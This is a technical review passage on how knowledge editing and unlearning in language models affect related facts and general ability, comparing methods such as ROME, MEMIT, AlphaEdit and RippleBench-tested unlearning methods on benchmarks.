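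Batorski and colleagues' overall score rewards low word overlap, which puts gradient difference first among these methods. Ranking them by resemblance to the retrained model changes the order. The retrained model scores only 0.61 on word overlap, because its answers can include correct guesses or words from the question. NPO is closer to it than gradient difference is on word overlap and probability, and equally close on extraction strength. MEMIT is also fairly close, though it loses more utility.

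Hossain and Kagal's results differ even more sharply depending on the test. Their model trained with gradient ascent shared no words with the right answers on nearly all of the forget set, yet it failed the comparison with the retrained model. IKE with "dummy" failed the same comparison, although it passed the usual tests of an edit almost perfectly, giving the new answer to every edited question and every rewording and leaving 89% of unrelated answers unchanged. This fits the distinction Yoon and colleagues draw between overwriting an answer and matching a retrained model.

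All of these comparisons used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even at this scale, the results depended on the base model and on the statistics used to protect old knowledge, so developers of larger models would have to repeat the comparisons with their own retain data.

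## Side effects of editing on related facts and general ability

When researchers used editors for unlearning, the edits often damaged facts the model should have kept. The same can happen when the aim is only to correct a fact. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may also place Pike Place Market there. It may put the Space Needle in Paris but still give the United States as its country. After a few thousand edits, it may no longer distinguish a positive film review from a negative one. An editor can avoid any one of these failures and still cause the others, so each needs its own test.

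### New answers that spread to neighbours

On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, a model edited to place one Seattle landmark in Paris passes if it still prefers Seattle to Paris for another Seattle landmark. Meng and colleagues compared several editors on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact records. In the table, constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight may move, and MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, relies on a second network.

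| Editor | Prefers new answer on paraphrases | Keeps old answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Plain fine-tuning left the model with the wrong preference on nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts. The model already got 17% wrong before the edit, so fine-tuning added about 73 percentage points. ROME added only about four. Constrained fine-tuning did equally well on these prompts, but the new answer carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases. An editor that hardly changes the model will always do well on neighbouring prompts, so the neighbour score is not very informative without the paraphrase score.

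One example edits GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. Before the edit, the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. It placed Millikan in medicine too when the edit was made with MEND, but still called him an astronomer when it was made with ROME. Astronomy is also wrong, but the example tests whether the edit changed the model's answer about him.

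The small losses add up when one model receives many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row and found that the neighbourhood score fell steadily, although nearly every new edit succeeded. AlphaEdit also damages neighbouring facts over 2,000 edits, though less than MEMIT does.

Newer results are harder to interpret. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that their editor's locality score on CounterFact was 11.3% after 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B and 8.8% after 10,000. The score may have been low before editing, since Lin and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen-3-4B got only 12.8% of neighbouring facts right before any change to its weights. If the two measures are comparable, most of the shortfall comes from facts the model got wrong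 before editing.

Neighbourhood prompts only cover subjects with an obvious connection to the edited one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that an edit can also disturb seemingly unrelated facts if the model represents them similarly to the edited fact. Its method scores pairs of facts by the cosine similarity of their hidden states to predict where an edit will do damage.

### Facts that should change with the edit

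If a model is edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say that the Space Needle is in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences the ripple effects of an edit, although other researchers also use the term for unwanted changes. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 false replacements for randomly chosen facts, and 1,000 false replacements for facts about popular subjects.

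One example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits has six types of test:

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
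| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that worked, and only test questions for which the model already knew the underlying facts. Even so, average accuracy on those questions was between 38% and 66%.

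Some individual scores are much lower than these averages. After MEMIT edits to popular subjects, GPT-2 XL got 6.7% of the logical generalisation questions right, but perfect scores on aliasing and preservation raised its average to 49.6%. Logical generalisation was generally harder for popular subjects, probably because more facts depend on them. After ROME edits, GPT-J's accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for the random facts and 5.5% for the popular ones.

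The relation specificity results are perhaps the most worrying. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, but only 34% to 39% of them afterwards, depending on the editor. In ROME and MEMIT, all facts about a subject share one key, a weakness that could explain these errors. But MEND has no such key and did slightly worse.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 test questions that LLaMA 7B got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer to 20.5% of them, declined to answer 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer to the rest. In most of these failures, the edit had disrupted the related fact without correctly updating it.

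Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, it scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method was tested only on questions about its own successful edits. The prompting method also requires someone to supply the right fact with every question, which defeats much of the purpose of changing the model.

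It isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh et al., 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller, instead of Michael Jordan, the NBA's most valuable player of 1998. Should the edit also make Miller a Chicago Bulls player? RippleEdits avoids most such questions by using 54 relations for which its designers wrote explicit rules, and by testing only facts within two steps of the edit. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) also derives its test questions from logical rules. Neither approach can settle cases where reasonable people would disagree about the consequences.

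Progress on this failure has been slow. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tests an editor called GLIME on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require a model to combine an edited fact with others. GLIME trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and general examples of good and bad responses. It also removes the parts of each update that would interfere with earlier edits. After a long series of edits, Llama 3.1 8B answered 18.4% of the multi-step questions correctly with GLIME, compared with 7.9% with AlphaEdit. When the model only had to pick the edited fact from four options, it scored 63.3% with GLIME and 43.4% with AlphaEdit.

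*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the strongest earlier method on 200 MQuAKE cases. The editor also received the other facts that had to change along each chain of reasoning. To pass, a model only had to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The result shows that editing related facts together helps, but not that an editor can infer the consequences of a single edit.

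### Loss of general ability

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing damages abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They tested Knowledge Neurons, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2. After making edits from zsRE, they evaluated the models on eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

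One edit with Knowledge Neurons reduced LLaMA 1's performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks, although the edit changed less than 1% of the weights. With ROME, performance fluctuated but declined as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, performance usually fell as more facts were inserted at once.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, in which edits change the weights too much while fitting the new facts. One ROME edit changed 20% of the entries in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their original values, and 15 edits changed 72.8% of the entries by that much. These figures show only that the weights drift. Their remedy, RECT, provides better evidence for the explanation. It keeps the 40% of an update's changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. With RECT, edits kept over 94% of their effectiveness and the models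 did better on most of the general tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem.

To find when this damage appears, Gupta and colleagues edited CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, regularly testing the models on four language tasks and on the earlier edits. With ROME, performance declined gradually, then collapsed after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits. After a collapse, the model had lost nearly all its earlier edits, could no longer do the language tasks and could not be edited reliably.

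With ROME, a single "disabling edit" triggered the collapse. Disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits, and they ruined the model even when Gupta and colleagues made them before any others, so they are a separate problem from the damage that builds up over many edits. MEMIT had no disabling edits. An edit that triggered a collapse late in a sequence was harmless at the start.

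*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) introduces R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME's code, and reports that GPT-J retained its performance on other tasks as edits accumulated. But in Jung and colleagues' tests on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, a long sequence of R-ROME edits reduced the model's score on the reading comprehension benchmark SQuADv2 from 50.3% to zero.

### Representation shattering

Weight drift doesn't explain why changing one fact can damage others. Nishi and colleagues studied this with a small transformer whose training data they controlled completely. They created 2,048 entities, represented by numbers, and arranged them in three different circular orders. Each order had eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four places away in either direction, which made 24 relations across the three orders. They trained the model on random walks through this network, in which one step might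 go from entity 1 to its neighbour four places clockwise in the first circle.

The two-layer model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each circle. It could also combine relations in ways it had not seen in training. When plotted, its internal representations of the entities formed rings that matched the circular orders. The model had evidently learned the overall arrangement and was using it to infer facts.

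An edit moves one entity to a place where it doesn't belong. If all the entities share one arrangement, the weight change that moves one of them can pull others out of position, a process that Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|_F}$$

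Each matrix D contains the distances between the representations of every pair of entities, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. R is zero if the edit changes none of these representations.

They then made false edits with ROME, replacing the correct neighbour with one between one and four places away from it. The table gives results for a circle whose facts the edit was meant to preserve.

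| Distance between old and new answer | Change in recall (points) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, R correlated closely with the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905).

Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose representations of the months also form a ring. A typical prompt was "January is followed eight months later by the month of", for which the right answer is September. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false answers to such prompts, all of them one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning benchmark.

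This is good evidence that distorted representations and lost abilities occur together, but weaker evidence that the distortion causes the loss, because moving an answer further probably also requires a larger weight change, which could cause both. Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. Edits to ordinary facts are also unlikely to do as much damage. Their small model stored all its knowledge in three rings, whereas a single ROME edit in GPT-J barely affected neighbouring facts. But the explanation suggests that a false answer close to the truth should do less harm than an arbitrary one, which matters when researchers choose test edits.

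### Editors for long sequences of edits

The most progress since 2024 has been on general ability. Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier collapses to the way updates add up. If an editor ignores earlier edits, as MEMIT does when it inserts facts one at a time, each edit may add a change of similar size, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits t. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. As these keys accumulate, later updates shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t, so the total grows only logarithmically with t.

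Their own method recalculates the combined solution after every edit. It keeps two running sums:

$$A_t = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{\top} + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top}, \qquad B_t = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of edit i, $r_i$ is the gap between the wanted output and the original layer's output, and $K_0$ contains the keys to protect. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between new and old knowledge. The edited matrix is

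$$W_t = W_0 + B_tA_t^{-1}$$

This is the solution MEMIT would find for one layer if all t edits had arrived together. Both sums grow with t, so their growth largely cancels, and the total change stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes the keys and gaps remain bounded. The match with batch editing is no longer exact when an editor works on several layers and each change affects the next layer's keys.

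Qwen3-8B still performed well after 10,000 edits. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th edit, its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, while success on the edits fell from 98.8% to 91.3%. The edited weights did grow, with the norm of the first edited layer rising from 170 to 212. AlphaEdit and one-at-a-time MEMIT failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. Liu and colleagues also tested RECT and three similar corrections on a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, and found that these delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

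Other recent editors have lasted even longer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports no collapse over 20,877 CounterFact edits, while the general scores of earlier editors fell to almost zero within about 4,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds largely steady scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. In *BetaEdit*'s test, all the editors remained effective after 10,000 edits when they used its method of protecting earlier edits. Several methods can therefore now prevent the kind of collapse that Gupta and colleagues observed.

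Stable benchmark scores don't rule out subtler damage, however. In many applications, a model receives documents from a search system and must decide whether to trust them over its own knowledge. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested this ability after 1,000 edits, using facts the edits had not targeted. In the clearest case, the edited model had the same MMLU score as the unedited one but was much worse at judging when to believe a document. The error measure for this judgment was about twenty times as high as after a matched random change to the weights, so the damage seems to come from editing in particular.

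### Edited models in realistic use

The edits themselves also work less well than the usual tests suggest. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editors to correct models' wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. Under the usual tests, about 96% of single edits succeeded. When Llama 2 7B had to answer as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%. Rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for R-ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

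Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test software supplies "Horacio" even if the model would have written something else, then checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". In real use, a wrong first word would usually make the rest of the answer wrong too.

The software also cuts off each answer at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues used this cut-off on Llama 3 8B, a judge model accepted 95.4% of the answers after R-ROME edits, but only 47.8% when the model was allowed to finish. Some answers repeated a name over and over, and others continued with false statements. Part of the drop may come from the model's ordinary tendency to keep writing, because the gap was smaller when the prompt included instructions (78.3% with the cut-off and 55.6% without it).

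After 1,000 edits in sequence, realistic success averaged 40.5% for fine-tuning and about 3% for the other editors. Inserting all 1,000 facts at once with MEMIT worked better than using smaller batches but succeeded less than 30% of the time. This matters for Liu and colleagues' method, which aims to match batch editing. Its success rate of over 90% measures whether the target answer is the most probable one, so it doesn't show that the model would give a usable reply.

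Jung and colleagues let the edited models write their own answers, and found that newer editors had narrowed the gap between success with and without teacher forcing. On MQuAKE, AlphaEdit's success rate in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.2% with teacher forcing to 60.4% without it, while GLIME's fell only from 93.7% to 83.0%. GLIME also kept most of the model's general ability. The model's score for following instructions fell from 53.2% to 48.6% after editing with GLIME, and to 20.9% after editing with WISE.

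Most of this evidence still comes from short factual prompts. In CounterFact, the model completes a sentence. In RippleEdits, it answers in at most 20 tokens, and even Yang and colleagues' more realistic test uses trivia questions. These benchmarks can detect a changed neighbouring fact, a missed consequence or a collapsed model, but they provide little evidence of how an edit affects a long report or a conversation. Even a small change of format can matter. When Gupta and colleagues edited facts in the form of zsRE questions and then tested the same facts as unfinished sentences, the model did not give the new answer in about 70% of cases.

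## Side effects of unlearning on related knowledge, compared with editing

A model that has unlearned how to weaponise anthrax should still know how vaccines work. Researchers usually check for unintended losses with a broad test like MMLU, but the average score can hide a loss in a single subject. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a model's losses at each distance from the unlearned topic.

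### Questions ordered by distance from the target

Rinberg and colleagues started from the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP and built their own test in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, named the main topic of each question. For a question on how anthrax toxin forms, the topic is *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 different topics.
2. A search system compared each topic with the articles in the English Wikipedia and returned the 1,000 most similar, in order.
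3. Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.

Many topics share neighbours, so this produced 352,961 different questions rather than almost three million. For influenza B virus, the first ten articles include other flu viruses. Rhinovirus comes between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity between 250th and 500th. After the 500th, the articles have little to do with the topic, and one is about database software.

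The original model θ and the unlearned model θ′ then answer the questions. Let U(θ, c′) be the share of questions about topic c′ that model θ gets right, and let d(c, c′) be the distance of that topic from the target c. The ripple curve is the average loss at each distance x:

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big]$$

If the original model correctly answers 80% of the questions at a given distance and the unlearned model correctly answers 65%, the curve is at 0.15 for that distance. Distance can be measured by an article's rank in the search results or by how similar its content is to the topic, and the main results use similarity.

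Rinberg and colleagues paid online workers to check the ranking of articles by distance from the topic. When one article was among the ten nearest and the other was much further away, the workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both articles were far from the topic, they agreed with it no more often than chance. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad bands of distance but not for small differences in rank.

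The test may also make distant losses look larger than they are, because it measures distance from one of the 584 topics at a time, while the tested models had unlearned biosecurity as a whole. An article can be far from one topic and close to another, and its questions then count at both distances. On average, each question counts at nearly eight distances. The far end of the curve therefore includes questions that are close to some other part of the target.

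### Eight methods and their curves

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight publicly released versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, each produced with a different unlearning method. Every method lowered accuracy most on knowledge close to the unlearning target, and nearly all of them did less damage on less related knowledge.

Accuracy recovered most smoothly with distance under ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject. Accuracy fell steeply and stayed low at every distance under gradient difference (GradDiff) and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which also trains the model to resist later attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in. Earlier evaluations had scored the same methods on MMLU and reported only small losses.

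Part of this contrast probably reflects how strongly each method unlearned. TAR and GradDiff also suppressed the target most strongly, and stronger suppression tended to go with larger accuracy losses on knowledge far from the target. Side effects also depend on when training stops. As training continued, accuracy declined steadily with RMU, whereas with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered, so stopping ELM too soon would cause worse side effects than letting it finish.

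Rinberg and colleagues checked whether the curves depend on the model by repeating the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and with RMU on Zephyr-7B. Each method's curve was nearly the same in every model, so they conclude that the curve is a property of the method. The evidence is good for ELM, which they tested in all four model families, but weaker for RMU, which they tested in two. They tested the other six methods only in Llama. By contrast, when researchers used editors for unlearning, the results varied a lot between base models.

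### Forgetting the test questions but not the concept

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on the closest RippleBench questions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept largely intact. If so, a method can damage a model's knowledge of ordinary biology and still let a user reach the hazardous knowledge by rewording the question. The WMDP score alone would not reveal either problem.

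However, only part of the gap between the two sets of questions is a failure. For example, the article closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about the weaponisation of anthrax, which the model should have forgotten. But the article closest to horizontal gene transfer is about homologous recombination, a standard topic in genetics that the model should keep.

The format of the questions may also exaggerate the gap. The right answer is C in 44.1% of RippleBench questions and B in another 37.6%. A model that always chose C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't matter when two models answer the same questions, but this comparison uses two different sets of questions. The gap also shrinks when they plot accuracy against similarity instead of rank.

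### Losses that broad tests miss

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found a similar decline with distance for knowledge unrelated to weapons. They took Wikipedia passages from ten subject areas, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 on passages about other subjects. The order was the same in a second model and with two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL, though those methods produced far smaller increases.

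Perplexity can rise without the model losing facts, so Su and colleagues also gave the Llama model trained with gradient ascent a multiple-choice quiz. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 points on the same subjects and 2.9 points on other subjects. The loss was much smaller outside the forget sets, and it was only slightly larger for the same subjects than for other ones. Plain gradient ascent does nothing to protect other knowledge, so these figures probably overstate the damage that a method with a retain term would do.

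Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning. For each pair of forget set and test set, they calculated how much of the rise in perplexity leaked from the forget set to the test set. They trained simple statistical models to predict this leakage from features of the texts, such as their similarity and length. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best model explained 82% of the variation in leakage when tested on each subject in turn after training on the others. On a separate subject kept aside for testing, the models explained between 57% and 71%. A developer could use such predictions to choose between possible forget sets.

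Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that an unlearned model can no longer answer. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. For example, a harmful text about which chemicals to mix for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They kept only questions that the original model could answer well. A judge model gave the lowest possible rating to as many as 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

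For questions on other subjects, the corresponding figure was 98.7%, but it is much less informative because Ko and colleagues had trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and then selected the ones with the worst answers. The figure is evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would come across one. When the researchers added the questions the model had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared elsewhere.

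*RA²* (2026) gives a smaller example of how MMLU can miss damage to related knowledge. Changing one setting of its unlearning method reduced accuracy on a test close to the forgotten material from 41.8% to 37.0%, while the ordinary MMLU score hardly changed.

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) describes earlier findings that unlearning most affects questions worded like the forgotten ones. For instance, making a model forget when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born may disturb its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" A test that orders questions by subject, as RippleBench does, would place Trump far from Varchi and could miss this effect.

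### Why damage gathers near the forgotten data

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) traces this kind of damage to activations that different facts share. After a model unlearned "The capital of France is Paris", it also got worse at recalling other facts. The activations for these facts closely resembled those for the French capital, because most of the information in them is general rather than specific to France. A weight change computed from such activations affects every fact that produces similar ones.

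Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out the effect exactly for linear regression, where a model's prediction is the product of its weights and the example's representation. Let $x_f$ be the representation of the example to be forgotten and $x_q$ that of another example. Each step of gradient ascent moves the weights along $x_f$, so after any number of steps

$$\text{change at } x_q = \frac{\langle x_q, x_f\rangle}{\langle x_f, x_f\rangle} \times \text{change at } x_f$$

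This is ROME's spillover rule with C set to the identity matrix. In these linear models, the effects of editing and gradient ascent therefore spread to neighbours for the same reason, though plain gradient ascent lacks the correction that C provides.

The damage is even more concentrated when measured by squared error relative to a retrained model. Dolgova and Stich show that the extra error grows with the square of the overlap. If all representations have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.6 has about 36 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.1.

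Their second explanation is that the training target can conflict with the remaining data. Some unlearning methods for image classifiers give the forgotten images random labels, but a model retrained without those images would still recognise many of them from similar images in the remaining data. Training towards random labels therefore conflicts with what the model learned from those similar images. Further training on the retain set can correct the model's outputs on the retained examples, but in their analysis, it doesn't fully correct its outputs on new examples that share directions with the forgotten ones.

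They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, by deleting half of the training images of couches. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses that effect.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
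| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on all retained images but by 33.1 points on retained couches. It also forgot too little, since the classifier still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches, about the same share as for the retained ones. Evidently it made the classifier worse at recognising couches in general without separating the deleted images from the others. Influence unlearning came close to retraining on the usual overall measures but had almost the same problem.

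The last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method. They train a small classifier on retained images that resemble the deleted ones, then use its predictions as targets for the deleted images. When they trained the small classifier on random retained images instead, the unlearned model recognised 20.0% of the deleted couches, far below the 47.4% that the retrained model recognised.

These experiments used image classifiers, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in a language model. The model's answers changed most on retained examples whose representations were close to those of the forget set. To reduce these changes, the paper proposes training more often on those examples.

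Dahal and colleagues also try to protect neighbouring facts. Their method, NEDS, adds ten related facts to the training for each fact to be forgotten. On Mistral-7B, NEDS scored 0.839 on retained facts, compared with 0.717 for NPO. On Llama 3 8B, NEDS removed much more of the target knowledge than NPO but scored 0.698 on retained facts, compared with 0.938 for NPO, so training on neighbours doesn't always prevent the side effects of stronger forgetting.

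### Overlapping concepts in image generators

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They tried to remove concepts such as "horse" from text-to-image models while keeping related ones such as "donkey". A model may still draw a horse when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack, so thorough removal has to cover indirect prompts too.

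For each concept, they recorded the model's internal activations on many prompts and estimated the entanglement coefficient κ, the share of the concept's activations that lie close to those of another concept. The estimate was 0.89 for dogs, which overlap with puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles.

Let ε be the highest probability that any prompt still produces the target after unlearning, and let γ limit how far activations for other concepts move on average. If L limits how quickly the model's output can change as its activations move, then

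$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The argument is that thorough erasure must move all the activations that produce horses. Some of these activations also occur when the model draws a donkey, so the edit must change the activations for donkeys too. Perfect erasure must therefore affect other concepts whenever κ is above zero.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. It treats the overlapping share of the horse's activations as a lower limit on the affected share of all other prompts. This requires an extra regularity condition, because horses may overlap heavily with donkeys and hardly at all with castles. The bound also concerns how far activations move, and a model may still draw donkeys well after its activations have moved.

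The experiments give more direct evidence of a trade-off. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods, including UCE and RECE. These two are closed-form edits like ROME, but they change the attention layers that receive the text prompt. RECE also searches for other inputs that would bring the target back, and removes those too. The table compares both methods with STEREO, which trains the model to resist such attempts to recover the target. Scores are averaged over five concepts, and the last two columns are relative to the original model.

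| Method | Target absent, direct prompts | Target present, indirect prompts | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

Using editing methods to erase a target does not avoid the trade-off between removing it and keeping its neighbours. RECE removed the targets almost completely but lost nearly half of the neighbours, whereas UCE kept most neighbours but often left the target in place. None of the thirteen methods removed the target on more than 90% of direct prompts while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours.

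It is less certain whether κ predicts how severe the damage is. With STEREO, the share of neighbours kept fell from 32.0% for castles to 1.8% for dogs, in exact order of κ, but even the castle, the least entangled target, lost about two thirds of its neighbours. For five further concepts, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, the ranking was consistent with the theory, but κ made little practical difference, as the average share kept over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

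### When a loss near the target is wanted

If a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, lower accuracy on questions about weaponising anthrax is desirable even if those questions were not in the forget set, because someone could otherwise piece the answers together from what remains. But if a company wants to delete one person's data, lower accuracy on facts about her colleagues is an unwanted side effect.

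Editing differs from unlearning because it requires specific new answers. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say that it is in France, and the edit has failed if the model is only unsure of the country. If the goal is instead to make the model forget where the Space Needle is, uncertainty about the country may be the right result, since naming the United States would reveal part of the location.

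A ripple curve compares the unlearned model with the original, so it doesn't show which losses are wanted and which aren't. Rinberg and colleagues therefore don't prescribe an ideal shape beyond a large loss near the target and a small one far away. Dolgova and Stich's comparison with a retrained model does separate wanted from unwanted losses, at least for data deletion. The retrained classifier recognised only about half of the new couches, so an unlearning method that reaches the same level has done no extra harm. WMDP has no such reference model, so someone has to decide which neighbouring knowledge should be removed.

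### Editing and suppression compared

The table shows how the side effects of the two operations differ, and which parts researchers have measured.

| | Editing | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Some take on the inserted answer (measured) | Accuracy falls, most of all near the target (measured) |
| What the model says instead | Often the inserted answer (measured) | Gibberish or refusals in some tests (measured); a likely alternative in others (inferred from the loss) |
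| Implied facts | Many don't change to match the edit (measured) | Many still reveal the old answer (measured) |
| Effect of distance | Damage declines as overlap falls (inferred from the algebra) | Damage declines with distance (measured) |

Most of the measured entries come from separate experiments with different models and questions. CounterFact, for example, can show that a model now gives the inserted answer for a neighbouring subject, whereas RippleBench records only whether an answer is right. RippleBench could also measure the effects of edits, but Rinberg and colleagues tested only unlearning methods.

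Luo and colleagues measured both operations on one scale. They applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to facts in economics, physics, history and biology, and had GPT-4o classify the failures in open-ended answers:

| Failure | AlphaEdit | ReLearn |
|---|---|---|
| The change spreads to related facts | 35% | 15% |
| The old answer remains | 20% | 35% |
| Related answers contradict each other | 30% | 12% |
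| Performance falls on unrelated tasks | 18% | 10% |

The edits spread too far, and the unlearning did not spread far enough. But Luo and colleagues wanted to update knowledge rather than erase it, so they used both ReLearn and AlphaEdit to train towards new facts. The results therefore compare two methods of insertion. ReLearn also changed the targeted knowledge less, raising accuracy on the new facts by at most 30%, while AlphaEdit achieved up to 50% or 60% in economics. A method that changes less will usually do less damage too. The paper is also inconsistent about where editing spreads most, naming broad concepts in one place and more specific ones in another.

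Patil and colleagues' comparison is better suited to isolating the effect of the objective because they used the same editor for both suppression and insertion. With ROME in GPT-J, suppressing an answer reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts almost as much as inserting one did. This suggests that the larger spread Luo and colleagues found with AlphaEdit comes from the method rather than the goal of inserting an answer.

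Dahal and colleagues used both editors and suppression methods to erase facts, and compared them on the same scale. The models had to retain other facts about the same subject, such as Einstein's country of birth when the target was his Nobel Prize. On Mistral-7B, the editors damaged knowledge of these related facts more than the suppression methods did. AlphaEdit reduced the score on them from 0.653 to 0.369 and WISE reduced it to 0.222, while NPO and gradient ascent raised it.

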